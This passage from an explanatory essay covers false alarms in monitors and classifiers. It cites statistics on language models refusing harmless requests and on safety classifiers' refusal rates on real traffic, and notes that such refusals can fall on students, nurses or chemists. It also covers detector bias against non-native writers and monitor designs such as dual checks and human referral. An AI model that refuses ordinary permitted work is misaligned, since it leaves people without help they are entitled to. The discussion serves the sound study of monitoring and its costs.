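The harmless requests that language models refuse typically resemble harmful ones. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built a test set, *XSTest*, with 250 safe prompts of this kind, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Such tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but they contain only difficult cases, so they don't measure the refusal rate that ordinary users see.

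In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how classifiers that block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons affected refusals in real traffic at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Adding the classifiers raised the refusal rate on a sample of conversations by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that was not statistically significant. A successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), had a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic.

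Both rates are far below the 5% in the opening example, but they still produce many refusals when traffic is heavy. In a million conversations, a rate of 0.38% means 3,800 refusals and a rate of 0.05% means 500. If 100 of the million conversations were dangerous and the newer classifier caught 95 of them, up to 405 of its 500 refusals would be false alarms, far fewer than the 49,995 that a 5% false-alarm rate would produce.

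The average refusal rate again doesn't show who gets refused. Suppose 1% of conversations are about toxicology, infectious disease or similar subjects, and all the refusals occur in these conversations. An overall rate of 0.05% then means that 5% of them are refused, and many of the people asking may be students, nurses or chemists. To measure this, a company would have to sort harmless conversations by subject and count the refusals in each group.

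### Essays that are too predictable

Many detectors of machine-written text treat low perplexity as a sign that a machine wrote the text, so they can wrongly flag a person's writing for being very predictable. A detector that rejects penguins makes the opposite mistake, because it flags legitimate examples for being unusual.

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as machine-written. About a fifth of the essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 97.8% by at least one. The detectors flagged an average of only about 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

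The two groups of writers differed in age and in the questions they answered, so the comparison alone does not establish that language background was the cause. A further experiment gives better evidence. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false alarm rate fell to 11.6%.

Newer tests suggest that detectors don't have to work this way. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment*, built detectors using essays from the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. The detectors were almost perfectly accurate, and the researchers found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. But training on essays from the same exam gave these detectors a great advantage, so a teacher who checks homework with a general-purpose detector can't assume it will be as accurate or unbiased.

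In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) instead changed the score, dividing a text's perplexity by a measure of how surprising one language model's predictions are to another. This partly corrects for text that is easy for any model to predict. The detector was equally accurate on non-native writers' original essays and on versions with corrected grammar.

### Separate thresholds for each group

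An obvious remedy is to give each group its own threshold. In the opening example, suppose a looser threshold for the rare kinds cuts their false alarm rate from 30% to 5%, which reduces their false alarms from about 3,000 to about 500. Suppose also that 20 of the 100 foreign inputs resemble the rare kinds, and that the monitor now catches half of those instead of 95%, or 10 instead of 19. The operator avoids about 2,500 false alarms but misses nine more foreign inputs. This is a good trade for a photo library but possibly a terrible one for an aircraft.

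The evidence for this remedy is mostly indirect. Separate calibration corrected uneven rates in the physics data described earlier, but it needs enough confirmed examples in every group. Recalibration by atypicality makes confidence more accurate for unusual inputs, but this doesn't show that a monitor raises fewer false alarms about them.

The LiDAR detector from Li and colleagues does something similar without explicit groups. It multiplies an ordinary OOD score $S$ by a learned weight $W$, which depends on the pattern of the model's predictions, and flags a point if the product exceeds a threshold $\gamma$. When the score is positive, this is the same as applying a different threshold to each prediction:

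$$S \cdot W > \gamma \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad S > \frac{\gamma}{W}$$

The threshold for a bicycle can therefore differ from the threshold for a building. But the weight depends on the class the model predicts, so a foreign object that the model misclassifies as a bicycle may get the bicycle threshold.

### A second check

Adding a second monitor can reduce false alarms or increase them, depending on how an engineer combines the two. Suppose two monitors make independent mistakes, and each catches 95% of out-of-distribution inputs and flags 5% of legitimate ones.

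| Rule for the million inputs | Foreign inputs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 95 | 49,995 |
| Reject if either monitor flags | 99.75 | 97,490 |
| Reject only if both flag | 90.25 | 2,500 |

Anthony and Kamnitsas rejected an image if either its Mahalanobis distance was too high or its softmax confidence was too low. The remaining diagnoses were more accurate and depended less on rulers and annotations, but the system rejected more images. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) also recommends using two scores, one for out-of-distribution inputs and one for likely errors.

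The "both" rule is the one that would help unusual but legitimate inputs, and the runway results allow a rough test of it. Dario and colleagues give figures for the OOD monitor, the error-based monitor, and the two combined under the "either" rule. Subtracting the combined figures from the sum of the separate ones gives the share of pictures that both monitors flagged. Jointly flagged pictures with an error made up about 1.0% of the whole test set, and those without an error made up about 1.4%.

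Under the "both" rule, the system would flag less than 2% of its correct answers, compared with 19% for the OOD monitor alone and 8% for the error-based one, but it would catch only about 5% of the errors. The rule works well in the invented example because each monitor catches 95% of foreign inputs. If each catches only a fifth of the errors, the two will rarely flag the same one.

Two monitors may also make the same mistake on penguins in particular, because looking unlike other birds can both place a penguin far from the average bird and lead to low confidence. The second check is more useful if it relies on different information, such as the aircraft's position or another photograph.

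*Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a version of the second check. A classifier that needs little compute screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to one that needs more, which makes the decision. This probably helps explain the low refusal rate, though the system changed in other ways too. The design's weakness is that exchanges the first classifier passes never reach the second.

### Referral to a person

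Referring flagged inputs to a person makes false alarms less harmful, though it doesn't reduce the number of alarms. A patient with a rare condition waits for a dermatologist instead of getting no answer, and a flagged student gets a conversation instead of a penalty. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* recommends that people review both the inputs a model is likely to get wrong and those from outside its training distribution.

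Reviewing the 50,090 alarms in the opening example at two minutes each would take about 1,670 hours, to find 95 foreign inputs. A reviewer who has dismissed several hundred false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next correct one too. If reviewers wrongly dismissed 10% of the correct alarms, nine or ten foreign inputs would get through. The 10% is only an illustration, because none of the monitor tests above measured how well people review alarms.

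Referral also requires someone who can tell whether a flagged example is legitimate and has time to do so. A pathologist can usually look at a slide again the next day, but a pilot about to land has only seconds to decide. A teacher often has no reliable way to find out who wrote an essay.

### Storing confirmed rare cases

A monitor that compares inputs with stored examples could learn from its false alarms. After a person confirms that a flagged penguin is a bird, the system would add it to its stored examples of birds, and similar penguins would be less likely to cause an alarm.

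The pathology detector from Kahya and colleagues suggests that adding confirmed cases over time could work with very few examples. It represents each disease by a prototype that gives equal weight to features from one slide and from a written description, and it needs no retraining. It did better than 40 other detectors, but the researchers tested it only on fixed lists of diseases and did not try adding cases.

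The score in this detector is the similarity to the closest prototype:

$$s(x) = \max_c \,\ell_c(x)$$

where $\ell_c(x)$ is the similarity of slide $x$ to the prototype of disease $c$. The detector flags a slide if $s(x)$ is too low. Adding a prototype can raise the maximum but never lower it. With a fixed threshold, every added disease therefore makes the detector accept the same slides as before or more, including foreign slides that happen to resemble the new prototype.

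A wrongly confirmed example is worse, because the monitor will keep accepting similar inputs until someone removes the example. Requiring several confirmed examples before accepting a new kind of input would reduce this risk, but it would also delay the benefit for the rarest kinds, which need it most. If the detector scores an input by the distance to its 50th nearest neighbour, storing one penguin example would make almost no difference.

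Storing an example in the monitor also doesn't change the classifier. If the classifier labels penguins as fish, a monitor that now accepts penguins will let the wrong label through. This makes the monitor worse by the error-based standard, so engineers would need to check the classifier's output on the new kind of example before setting the monitor to accept it.

### A classifier with broader experience

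Averly and Chao's results suggest another remedy, improving the classifier instead of the monitor. They used the cartoons, origami and toys of ImageNet-R to test several versions of CLIP, a network trained on a very varied collection of images and captions. In these tests, the softmax threshold accepted 95% of ordinary photographs, whether or not the classifier had labelled them correctly.

| Classifier | Pictures labelled correctly | Pictures flagged | Pictures accepted with a wrong label, at least |
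|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 36.2% | 28.4% | 35.4% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 version | 60.6% | 7.7% | 31.7% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 version | 77.6% | 5.9% | 16.5% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 version | 87.7% | 3.9% | 8.4% |

The last column is the share accepted minus the share labelled correctly. The true share of wrong answers accepted must be at least that high, since the monitor can't have accepted more correct answers than there were.

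With the largest CLIP network, the monitor flagged these unusual pictures less often than ordinary photographs. Raising so few alarms means that some wrong labels get through, and there can be many of them. With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, the false alarm problem was much smaller than with the standard network, but the monitor let through wrong labels on nearly a third of the pictures. This may be partly because that version was also less accurate on ordinary photographs, at 59.8% against the standard network's 76.1%. A threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary photographs then has to accept many uncertain answers.
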